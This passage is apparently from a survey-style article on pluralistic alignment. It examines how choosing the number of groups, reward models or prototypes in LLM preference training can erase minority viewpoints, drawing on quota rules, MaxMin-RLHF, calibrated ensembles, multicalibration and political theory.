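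| Single prompt with the topic only | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE had the highest average in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The five-statement slates are the most relevant to the choice of K. They were two to three times as long as PROSE's and still scored lower, partly because some people were matched to a statement they disliked. Boehmer and colleagues conclude that five statements weren't enough to cover the range of opinion.

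No human rated any of these slates, though. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, estimated what each person would think of them. The test statements all came from PROSE's own run and could include ones already on its slate, which probably favours PROSE. The evidence that a word budget works better than a fixed number is promising, but weaker than the evidence from the abortion pilot, where people gave the ratings.

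### Quotas in a chatbot's answers

In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply the quota to a chatbot's replies. They study a system that answers a contentious question by simulating members of a population, such as the user's country, and combining what they say. Simulating everyone would be too slow, so the system must pick K people. The researchers use a stricter version of justified representation, under which a like-minded group with twice the quota has a claim to two places, a group with three times the quota has a claim to three, and so on.

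In one example, simulated people were asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when they invest, and about 80% said yes. With K at 4, a group needs 25% to claim a place, so the dissenters had no claim. If the 80% all held the same view, they could claim three of the four places. The rule would allow a dissenting response in the fourth but wouldn't require one. To many users, a proportional answer to a yes-or-no question would still seem incomplete if it left out "no".

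A larger K would protect the dissenters in principle, but the experiments suggest the protection becomes less reliable. Kraiczy and colleagues tried every K from 3 to 10 on political questions and personal advice. Their method predicts what each simulated person would say, then runs only the K simulations it selects. It met the rule more often than k-means or random choice at every K, but all three methods did worse as K grew. The researchers suspect small groups are more sensitive to errors in the predictions. Running every simulation first would meet the rule every time, but it would take much more computation.

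### Electoral thresholds

Many countries set an electoral threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to win seats. A threshold is harsher than a quota because it excludes smaller parties even when there are seats to spare. A quota guarantees a place to groups that reach it but leaves open what happens to the rest, so C could still get the fifth statement out of five. The Dutch lower house has 150 seats, and a party needs 1/150 of the vote, about 0.67%, to enter. In Germany, a party generally needs 5%, which is proportional to about 30 seats in the German parliament.

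Supporters of thresholds argue that they keep out fringe movements and that a parliament of many tiny parties struggles to form a stable government. Opponents object that votes for parties below the threshold count for nothing. In Turkey's 2002 election, which had a 10% threshold, about 45% of votes went to parties that won no seats, and the winning party took about two-thirds of the seats with 34% of the vote. Turkey lowered its threshold to 7% in 2022. Thresholds can also reduce the support they are meant to measure, because people abandon small parties they like for fear of wasting their vote.

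The argument about stable government hardly applies to an AI answer, which can set out opposed views without forming a coalition. The need to keep answers short and the worry about giving weight to positions that almost nobody holds are still reasonable grounds for some minimum, but not for a high one. The same distortion would also occur in an AI answer. If a developer dropped every group below 15% and divided C's space among the others, A would have two-thirds of the answer with 60% of the people.

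### What the quota leaves open

Someone still has to set the budget. Fish and colleagues treat the number of statements as given. Where several numbers are acceptable, they suggest generating a slate for each and keeping the one that fits best, as analysts do when choosing a number of clusters. This brings back the problem of weighing fit against length. Boehmer and colleagues' method does avoid having to pick the "right" number of statements, as they say, but someone has to pick the number of words instead. Kraiczy and colleagues say that K "must be tailored to the application context". A designer who shortened a chatbot's replies to suit a phone screen would be raising the size a minority group needs to claim representation, perhaps without realising it.

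Whoever defines the population has similar power. C might be 10% of a country, 30% of one city and 2% of the world. With five statements, it would have a claim only in the city. In a consultation that anyone can join, an organised group could also reach the quota by recruiting members.

Even so, expressing the choice as a quota lets the public debate it. Most people could have an opinion on whether a view held by one person in ten should be guaranteed a place, but few could say whether a silhouette score of 0.61 justifies a third group.

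A small group may also have a strong claim to representation for reasons other than its size, such as when a decision affects its members more than anyone else. German electoral law, for instance, exempts parties of recognised national minorities from the 5% threshold, and in 2021 the party of the Danish minority won a seat with about 0.1% of the national vote. A developer could likewise treat the quota as a minimum and reserve extra places, but would need a rule other than size to decide who gets them.

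## Methods that avoid fixed groups

Quota rules let a developer fill a slate without first dividing people into groups. Some training methods also avoid fixed groups, either by using a mixture of reward models or by fitting a reward model to each person. Each of these methods still requires someone to choose a number.

### Why people may not fit a group

Sorting people into fixed groups assumes that those who side with a group on one question will side with it on the next. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that preferences depend too much on context for this to hold, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A reward model for "women over 60" would have to give one score to an answer that some of them like and others reject. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) note in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that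 people's judgments also shift over time as they gain experience, meet new situations or change their goals.

Many preference datasets also lack the information needed to form groups. They record only which answer most annotators preferred, and omit who chose each answer and how the votes split.

Even when developers know which annotator made each choice, clustering may bring little benefit. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, had this information for 21 annotators who chose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and separate models for two clusters were right 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence against groups in general, because these annotators were probably unusually alike. According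 to *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), the dataset's creators gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with them often enough.

### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces groups with an ensemble, a set of K reward models whose weights add up to 1. Each reward model picks a winner in every comparison between two answers. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the reward models that prefer an answer always equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The calibration error is

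error = average of (p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer, p̂ is the weight of the reward models that do, and the average covers all comparisons. The developer needs to know how the votes split but not who cast them.

The ten-statement survey works as an example if each statement is a choice between a "yes" and a "no" answer. Across the whole sample, 58% prefer "yes" on statements 1–8 and 66% on statements 9–10.

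| Reward models, with weights | "Yes" on 1–8 | "Yes" on 9–10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's view (100%) | 100% | 100% | 0.164 |
| A's view (60%), B's view (40%) | 60% | 60% | 0.001 |
| A's view (58%), B's view (34%), C's view (8%) | 58% | 66% | 0 |

The weights in the last row differ slightly from the groups' sizes because a random tenth of everyone's answers depart from their group's view. Adding a second reward model removes almost all the error. Adding C's view removes only the last 0.001, so a developer who stopped when the error was small would probably stop before adding it.

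### How many reward models are enough

The paper proves that some ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward models has an error of at most ε, however large or varied the population is. In the proof, K annotators are drawn at random, and each is given a reward model that reproduces their choices exactly. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the average squared gap between p and the sample's share is p(1 − p)/K. This is at most 1/(4K), which it reaches when p is one half. At least one possible sample has an error no larger than the average, so 1/(4ε) reward models, rounded up, are enough.

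Achieving an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of ten percentage points, therefore requires at most 25 reward models. Halving the gap to five points raises the limit to 100. Real populations may need far fewer models, as in the ten-statement survey. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble, since nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP.

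With this theorem, a developer doesn't have to ask how many groups exist, but does have to decide how much error to accept. Even a small error can leave out a minority. If 10% of people dissent on every question and the ensemble always sides with the other 90%, the error is 0.1², or 0.01. A developer who accepted that error could leave out the same 10% of people on every question. Drawing annotators at random, as in the proof, makes this less likely. A sample of 25 would include at least one dissenter about 93% of the time, although a sample of seven would do so only about 52% of the time.

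In practice, the researchers train reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error the earlier ones leave. They tried ensembles of up to eight on four datasets, one of which used machine-generated scores instead of human votes. Two to four reward models were enough to beat any single model that always picks a side. This is a weak test, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split without picking a side. The gains tapered off at around six reward models.

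The human datasets also had only about four to eight annotators per comparison. With four annotators and a true split of 60–40, chance adds 0.06 to the measured error. This addition is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't bias the choice between them, but it makes a true error of 0.01 hard to verify.

### Why pooled votes don't reveal the groups

A perfectly calibrated ensemble need not contain the views that people hold. The following three reward models also match the ten-statement survey exactly:

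- "yes" to everything, with a weight of 24%
- "yes" to statements 1–8 and "no" to 9–10, with a weight of 34%
- "no" to statements 1–8 and "yes" to 9–10, with a weight of 42%

Together they choose "yes" 58% of the time on statements 1–8 and 66% on 9–10, so the error is zero. But B's view, which is typical of 30% of people, is missing. C's view has 42% of the weight, and another 34% goes to a combination that isn't typical of any group.

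More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the groups, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same totals. The researchers therefore look for any calibrated ensemble instead of trying to recover the groups. That is adequate for a distributional model but a serious problem for a steerable one, since a member of B might find no suitable perspective to choose. An ensemble calibrated on pairs of answers may also give the wrong shares when people choose among three or more.

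### Does removing outliers remove noise or dissent?

An ensemble could match the votes well and still contain a reward model that endorses behaviour most people would strongly reject. To identify such models, the researchers use a disagreement score, which is the chance that a reward model and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different answers in a random comparison. They define an outlier as a reward model whose score exceeds

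β × (lowest possible score) + (β + 1)√ε

where ε is the ensemble's calibration error and the developer chooses β, which must be at least 2. They prove that outlier models have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that an ensemble without them can have an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². With β at 11 and a starting error of 0.0001, outliers have at most a tenth of the weight and the final error is at most about 0.012.

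The score can't distinguish noise from consistent dissent. A reward model that chose at random would disagree with people half the time, so its score would be 0.50. In the ten-statement survey, A's view scores 0.40, C's 0.53 and B's 0.60. B's and C's views score worse than random choice, so any cutoff low enough to remove the random model would remove them too.

The definition of an outlier protects minorities in a divided population. The lowest possible score in the survey is 0.40, so even with β at 2 an outlier would need to score above 0.80, and no reward model can score above 0.60. But the procedure in the proof removes the reward models furthest from the ensemble's average, up to 1/(β − 1) of the weight, whether or not they meet the definition. With β at 3, the limit is half the weight, and the procedure would remove B and C from the calibrated ensemble, leaving only A.

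A developer could avoid this by removing only reward models that meet the definition. But in a population that mostly agrees, the lowest possible score is close to zero, and a small group with coherent but unusual views could meet the definition too. Theorems about average error can't justify excluding that group, because the average hardly changes when a small group loses its reward model.

### Weights that change with the prompt

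Another method keeps several reward models but lets their influence vary by subject. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train K reward models, which they call heads. The predicted chance that someone prefers answer y to answer z is

P = Σ_k w_k(x) / (1 + e^−(r_k(y) − r_k(z)))

where x is the prompt, r_k is the score from head k and w_k(x) is that head's weight for this prompt. A small network called a router sets the weights. It might favour a head that rewards humour when the prompt asks for a joke, and one that rewards precision when the prompt is about a web protocol.

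Two heads could match every percentage in the ten-statement survey. If one gives A's answers and the other gives B's, each with the usual 0.9 probability, the router can weight A's head at 60% on statements 1–8 and 70% on statements 9–10. This counts C's members correctly on every statement without giving them a head. But a router that receives only the prompt can't distinguish a member of C from a member of B, so it can't give either a personal answer.

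A second stage of training adds context, such as a user's instructions. The router learns from about 50 labelled examples for each quality that users might care about, and shifts weight towards the heads that best predicted the choices. With enough information about a member of C, the router could use B's head for the first eight statements and A's for the last two, which would make C's view available even though K is 2.

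Shen and colleagues treat K as a setting for the experimenter to choose. They used ten heads on a dataset called RPR, which covers nine qualities such as clarity and humour, and five on HelpSteer2, which covers five. They then varied the number:

- With too few heads, accuracy fell. On RPR, even five heads were too few to capture the range of preferences.
- With more heads than necessary, the accuracy of the best heads stayed about the same, and the surplus heads tended to receive low weights.
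- A larger K made the router harder to train, so it needed more labelled examples.

Shen and colleagues conclude that overestimating K is relatively harmless. Their measure favours this conclusion, because they report the best head for each quality, and the best of many heads will seldom look worse than the best of a few. They suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated, but somebody has to decide how similar two heads must be to merge them. In the ten-statement survey, B's and C's heads would make the same prediction on eight statements and might well be merged.

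The benefit also varied between datasets. With context, the full system was right 82% of the time on RPR, compared with 66% for a single reward model, but on HelpSteer2 the figures were 78% and 76%. Both datasets concern the qualities of a good answer, so these results may not apply to moral or political disagreement.

Shen and colleagues also warn that a head may learn harmful preferences. They recommend checking heads against safety tests and switching off any that score unsafe answers highly. A high disagreement score is a weaker reason to remove a head, because it depends on how many people share the head's preferences and not on whether those preferences are harmful.

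### Personal reward models

A developer can also give everyone their own reward model, but training each one separately would take thousands of choices per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce this number by building every personal reward model from the same few components:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_j λ_ij φ_j(x, y)

Here φ_j is component j's score for answer y, which is the same for everyone, and λ_ij is the weight person i puts on that component. The number of components has the same role as K.

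The number of components can be smaller than the number of viewpoints. In the ten-statement survey, one component could correspond to answering "yes" to statements 1–8 and another to answering "yes" to statements 9–10. Members of A would have positive weights on both, members of B negative weights on both, and members of C a negative weight on the first and a positive weight on the second. Two components therefore represent three groups, and could also represent anyone with a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. With only one component, everyone would lie on a single scale from A to B, and C's members would be near B.

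Shenfeld and colleagues learn the components from a table of who preferred which answer. A new user then answers 10 to 20 questions, which the system selects to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. In a test with 28 volunteers, the researchers used 15 of each person's choices to learn their weights and another 15 to test the result. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

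The researchers gave the system 40 choices per user and varied K, the number of components. Accuracy improved little beyond six components. A plot of how much variation each component explained had an elbow at about the same place, and the researchers suggest using this elbow to choose K. Six may not be the right number for real people's preferences, because language models simulated many of the preferences in this dataset. A system with fewer choices per user might also do better with fewer components.

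Chen, Rege and colleagues use prototypes instead of fixed groups. Each prototype is an ideal point in a space of possible answers, and each person's own ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. In their model, people prefer answers closer to their own ideal point. The researchers object to methods in which "the system designer decides the number and axes" of preference. Their method learns the axes from data, but the designer still chooses the number of prototypes.

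The researchers varied K, the number of prototypes, on simulated and real data. When they simulated users with two to six different interests, such as art or mathematics, accuracy approached 100% as K reached the number of interests, provided there were enough users and choices. On real choices between Reddit summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. K may have made so little difference there because the Reddit data came from a strict rubric, but this still leaves the evidence for several prototypes resting mainly on differences that the researchers built into the data. More prototypes also require more answers from each new user, because there are more weights to learn.

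A workshop abstract for *PAL* proposes using cross-validation, a form of held-out prediction, to set the model's complexity. As with clusters, this method could miss a prototype that helps only a small minority.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails for people who fall outside the range of the prototypes. In the method's simplest form, prototypes at A and B could not represent C, because every average of the two leans the same way on all ten statements. They suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive, which would let K grow but require a rule for when a user is different enough to need a new prototype.

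Estimates for individuals can also be unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating a user's estimated weights as certain. Someone who has answered five questions would get weights more precise than five answers can support.

Sun and colleagues examine users whose preferences differ from any in the training data. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the network behind language models, can't always infer such a person's preferences from either-or choices, however many there are. In their analysis, adding the time the person takes over each choice solves the problem, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The limit comes more from that network than from the choices themselves, because ordinary logistic regression, which Shenfeld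 and colleagues use, can estimate a new person's weights from enough varied comparisons if the shared components are right.

### Echo chambers and unchosen groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also gives a social reason for keeping K small. Tailoring a model to each user could reinforce their biases, create "echo chambers" and increase polarisation. The paper has no experiment on this, but the concern is reasonable for contested subjects. A personal reward model learns which answers someone likes, and people may like answers that confirm their beliefs.

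The objection is weaker when the preferences concern style, since a preference for short answers seems unlikely to confine users to their own political views. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the components they had learned from simulated users, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

A small K doesn't prevent echo chambers either. If a steerable model has three reward models and always uses group B's for members of group B, those users may hear as little of group A's case as they would from a personal model. Including positions the user rejects probably matters more than the number of reward models. A developer could personalise only tone and length and give everyone the same range of views on contested questions.

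The best argument for personal models is that they don't assign people to groups they did not choose. Even if an analyst would merge groups B and C, a personal model could learn where C's members disagree with B from the choices those members make. For a private conversation, this seems to matter more than an untested risk of echo chambers, at least if the model still presents opposing views.

But users don't choose the components any more than they choose their group, and a list of weights is harder to dispute than a label such as "Left-Out Left". Letting people see and change their weights would help. Personalisation also doesn't work when many people have to read the same answer, as in a public consultation. The author of a shared summary still has to decide whether to include the position of C's members.

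## How too few groups erase minorities

A developer can record every answer from members of a minority and still lose their viewpoint by using too few groups. A partition erases a viewpoint when no group has it as its typical view. In the ten-statement survey, an analyst who relies on the silhouette score merges C into B, and C's combination of "no" on statements 1–8 and "yes" on 9–10 is then not typical of any group.

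### Erased, outvoted or underweighted

A view can also be missing from an AI answer because it lost a vote or because the developer gave it too little weight. These problems look alike to the people affected but have different remedies.

| | What happens to group C | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | C has its own group, counts for its full 10%, and the majority wins | A different decision rule, or more supporters |
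| Underweighted | C has its own group but counts for only 5% | A higher weight |
| Erased | C's members count as members of B's group | A different partition |

Raising a merged group's weight can make erasure worse. With two groups weighted by size, A at 60% and the merged group at 40%, a model that matches them answers "yes" to statements 9 and 10 about 66% of the time. If the developer raises the merged group's weight to 80% to help the minority, the model answers "yes" only 42% of the time, which moves it away from C on the only two statements that separate C from B. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, no weighting of a system's components can recover a perspective that none of them represents.

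Losing a vote isn't unfair in itself, since somebody has to lose when people disagree about a single decision. An outvoted group can still point to its share of the vote and argue its case again. But if the developer publishes only the profiles of A and the merged group, C's members can't even show that their position exists.

### Why overall scores can miss it

Suppose a steerable model answers for each person with the typical view of their group. With three groups, it gets about 90% of everyone's answers right. With two, it still gets 90% right for A and B, but for C it gets only 74% right overall and 10% on statements 9 and 10. Accuracy across the whole sample falls from 90% to 88.4%, a drop that a developer could easily dismiss.

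A model's overall figures can also be perfect when it is wrong about every group, as with Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical model that swaps the preferences of two equal groups. Errors cancel even more easily when the minority is small. If a model is wrong by 0.6 about half the population, the errors cancel only if it is wrong by 0.6 in the opposite direction about the other half. If it is wrong by 0.6 about a tenth of the population, an opposite error of only 0.07 about everyone else is enough.

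Checking each group separately helps, but a good average can still hide a missing answer. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of the subgroup chose.

### One reward model and a shrinking minority

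Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, examined what happens to a minority when a developer trains one reward model on everybody. With unlimited data, this model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. They prove that its distance from the right reward model for a sufficiently distinctive group u is at least

ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

where η_u is the group's share, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. The minimum distance grows as the group shrinks, but not dramatically. Going from half the data to one-eleventh raises 1 − η_u from 0.50 to 0.91.

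The effect in their experiment was much larger. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the researchers varied the ratio of the two groups. The last column shows accuracy recalculated for a test population with the same ratio as the training data.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
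| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When majority annotators outnumbered minority annotators 10:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Most of that drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, when the minority was still a third of the annotators. But a developer who tested the 10:1 model on a typical mix of users would find it slightly more accurate than the 1:1 model. Chakraborty and colleagues weighted the two groups equally, so their overall accuracy figure did show a decline, from 68.6% at 1:1 to 56.8% at 10:1.

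### Training for the worst-off group

Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, borrows the egalitarian principle that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. It works in three steps:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle.
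3. In each round of training, the procedure finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

With 60 simulated annotators and the number of groups correctly set at two, the second step put every annotator in the right group within four rounds. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin's answers won 56–60% of comparisons by the minority's standards. Answers from a model trained with a single reward model, on a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority data, won only 45–46%.

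That comparison overstates MaxMin's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin on equal amounts of data from each group. A single reward model trained on equal amounts had a win rate of 52–54%, which reduced MaxMin's advantage to eight percentage points for one pair and two or three for the others. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily produce the smaller differences.

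Another experiment used film reviews, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can satisfy both groups. When groups want opposite things, helping one means giving the other less of what it wants, and MaxMin ignores their sizes. If 90% of one group want "yes" and 90% of the other want "no", MaxMin produces an even split, even if the second group is 1% of the population. That may be right when a small group has much more at stake, but it's hard to defend as a general rule for contested questions.

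### When the minority has little data

The worst-off group is often the one with the least data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, argue that MaxMin protects such a group least, because it learns each group's reward model only from that group's choices. The bound on the reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so a group that supplies 1% of the data has a bound about ten times as large as the full dataset would give. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment, MaxMin brought a minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

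Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's data and gives each group its own weights on those traits. For example, if both groups value correct answers, the majority's choices also help the system recognise correctness for the minority. The table shows how well each method served the minority on film reviews and maths problems, using the researchers' own scoring formula. A model trained with the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and about 0.415 on maths.

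| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared traits | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but on the maths problems separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. This is probably because sharing pulls the minority's reward model towards the majority's, which helps when the minority has little data but hurts when it has enough of its own. The results are noisy, since MaxMin did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. The researchers simulated both groups and knew who belonged to each.

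Sharing data with group B would help group C on the eight statements where they agree, but it could blur their differences on the other two. C could then have its own reward model and still end up with something close to B's view.

### Varying the number of groups

The experiments above all used two groups, but the film experiment by Wang and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 50. The table gives the full results for the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups.

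| Groups | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10.1 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 16.9 | 26.9 |

The gap was smallest at 20 groups, which also had the best silhouette score, and rose sharply from 30 groups onward. Between 1 and 15 groups it fluctuated without a clear trend. The sweep is therefore better evidence of harm from too many groups than from too few.

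It also isn't clear that the figures measure the same thing. With a single group, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups should be zero, so the reported 10.1 must come from some other division of the users. If the remaining figures each use the groups from training, each one compares different groups. A better test would vary the groups used in training but always evaluate on the same fine division of users. Otherwise, a minority that is merged into a larger group for training disappears from the evaluation too.

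Wang and colleagues also tested whether it matters who is in each group. With ten groups, accuracy was 75.7%. When they assigned people to the ten groups at random, it fell to 72.0%, about the same as the 71.9% for ordinary training without groups. Adding groups therefore helps only if the new groups reflect real differences between people. In the ten-statement survey, an analyst could go from two groups to three by splitting A, and C would still have no group.

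### Majority votes among raters

Developers can also lose minority views before forming any groups, by reducing several people's ratings of an answer to a single label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters of the same answer disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

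Some of this disagreement correlated with gender and race. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they are probably differences in odds, not in points on the rating scale.

The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. The method of combining ratings made a larger difference:

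| How the researchers combined toxicity ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it gives the model more examples. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as taking one person's rating does. This suggests that the dissenting ratings contained useful information. A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no scale did, by 0.242 versus 0.198.

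These results don't show that keeping raters' disagreement represents minorities better. Ali and colleagues tested who rates and how to handle disagreement in separate experiments, and they measured toxicity with one automated judge instead of asking each group whether the model suited it. A model could score as less toxic while the gap between men's and women's satisfaction stayed the same.

Dividing people by gender or race would not fix the problem either. Agreement about toxicity within the social groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model for "women" would still have to average over women who disagree.

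### Groups the partition doesn't contain

A rule that protects the worst-off group can help only the groups on the developer's list. Suppose a steerable model answers separately for A and the merged group, and the developer tries to raise the lowest satisfaction score on statements 9 and 10. If the model answers "yes" for A and "no" for the merged group, 90% of A and 70% of the merged group get the answer they want. The merged group is worse off, so the developer looks for a better answer for it.

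Suppose a minority, C, is merged into a larger group, and the model answers "no" to a question. Switching to "yes" would raise satisfaction among C's members from 10% to 90%, but it would lower the merged group's score from 70% to 30%. A rule meant to protect the worst-off therefore keeps "no", even though nine in ten of C's members reject it. Their objections look like ordinary disagreement within a group that is doing fairly well.

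Developers can try to protect minority groups without identifying them first. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training a model to do better for whichever group it serves worst, counting only groups above a chosen minimum share of people. With a minimum of 10%, this could protect C even if nobody had identified it. But the developer has to choose the minimum, and the worst-served people may include careless raters as well as principled dissenters.

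### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Another response is to name very many groups and let them overlap. One person could count as a woman, a renter, a rural resident and a rural renter at the same time. The best-known guarantee of this kind is multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination. A forecast is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives a 30% chance, 30% turn out to be "yes". A multicalibrated forecast meets this standard within every group on a list. For a group g, the error is

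Σ_v | E[ g · 1(forecast = v) · (v − y) ] |

where g is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the sum covers every value v that the forecast can take.

This method can expose a merged group that nobody has identified. Suppose a model forecasts a 30% chance of "yes" on statement 9 for all 40 members of B and C, which is correct on average. Half of these people rent their homes, including eight of C's ten members. Among the renters, 42% say "yes", so checking a list of groups that includes renters would reveal an error of 12 percentage points. Correcting it would raise the forecast for renters to 42%, still far below C's actual 90%. The method works well only if some group on the list closely matches C.

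*Labels have Human Values* (2026) applies the idea to subjective labels, such as judgments about offensive text. It assigns each annotation to one or more "value groups", then trains a model to be calibrated on all of them. Because it groups annotations instead of people, one person's answers can belong to different groups. A member of C could be grouped with B on one statement and with A on another. Someone still has to choose the number of value groups.

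These guarantees also need more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Adding groups takes comparatively little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of their number.

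Small groups get weaker protection because the error formula averages over the whole population. With an error of 0.01, the forecast can be off by ten percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and completely wrong for a group that makes up 1%. The original 2017 guarantee likewise covered collections of large groups.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for training on preferences. Its method learns a starting policy for each named group, then answers each user with a weighted mix of the policies for all of that user's groups. No fixed mix of answers should then beat the trained model by more than a small margin within any group. Training separately for every combination of memberships would be far less practical, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

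They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They measured how much higher each group's average rating could have been with the best fixed mix of coffees. For the worst-served group, this shortfall was 8% with their method, 12% with coffees chosen at random, and 28% with a standard method that treats everyone as one population. The standard method raised average satisfaction but left its worst-served group worse off than random choice would have.

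The proven guarantee requires far more people than this experiment used. With the coffee study's settings, one comparison each from about 1.9 million people is enough to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that no fixed mix will win by more than 55 to 45 in a group with a tenth of the population. That number depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups. Going from six groups to 600 roughly doubles it, while reducing the smallest group to 1% of the population multiplies it by ten.

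Developers also have to name the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to. The guarantee is strongest for groups whose members share a favourite answer. If C appears only as a quarter of a larger group, a model can meet the guarantee for that group and still leave C's members dissatisfied.

### Small groups with a claim whatever their size

Developers need a reason for including one small group on the list and not another. The n/K quota is based only on size, but several political theorists have argued that some groups deserve representation however small they are.

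In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young argues that oppressed groups have a claim to group representation, but she doesn't extend it to groups that merely share an interest or an ideology. She describes five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, violence and cultural imperialism. Under cultural imperialism, a society treats the dominant group's experience as everyone's. Something similar happens when a single reward model learns the majority's taste and a developer treats it as human preference.

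In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Anne Phillips argues that it matters who speaks as well as which ideas they express. Excluded people may have concerns that no party has put into words. For an AI developer, adding a group to the partition may come too late, because if nobody from the group helped write the survey, the group's main concern may not be among the ten statements.

Will Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) distinguishes two grounds for special representation. A group that faces systematic disadvantage has a claim until the disadvantage ends. National minorities, such as Indigenous peoples, have a more lasting claim based on their right to govern themselves. Melissa Williams argues in *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998) that groups that suffered discrimination in the past and remain unequal today have good reason to distrust representatives from the groups that excluded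 them.

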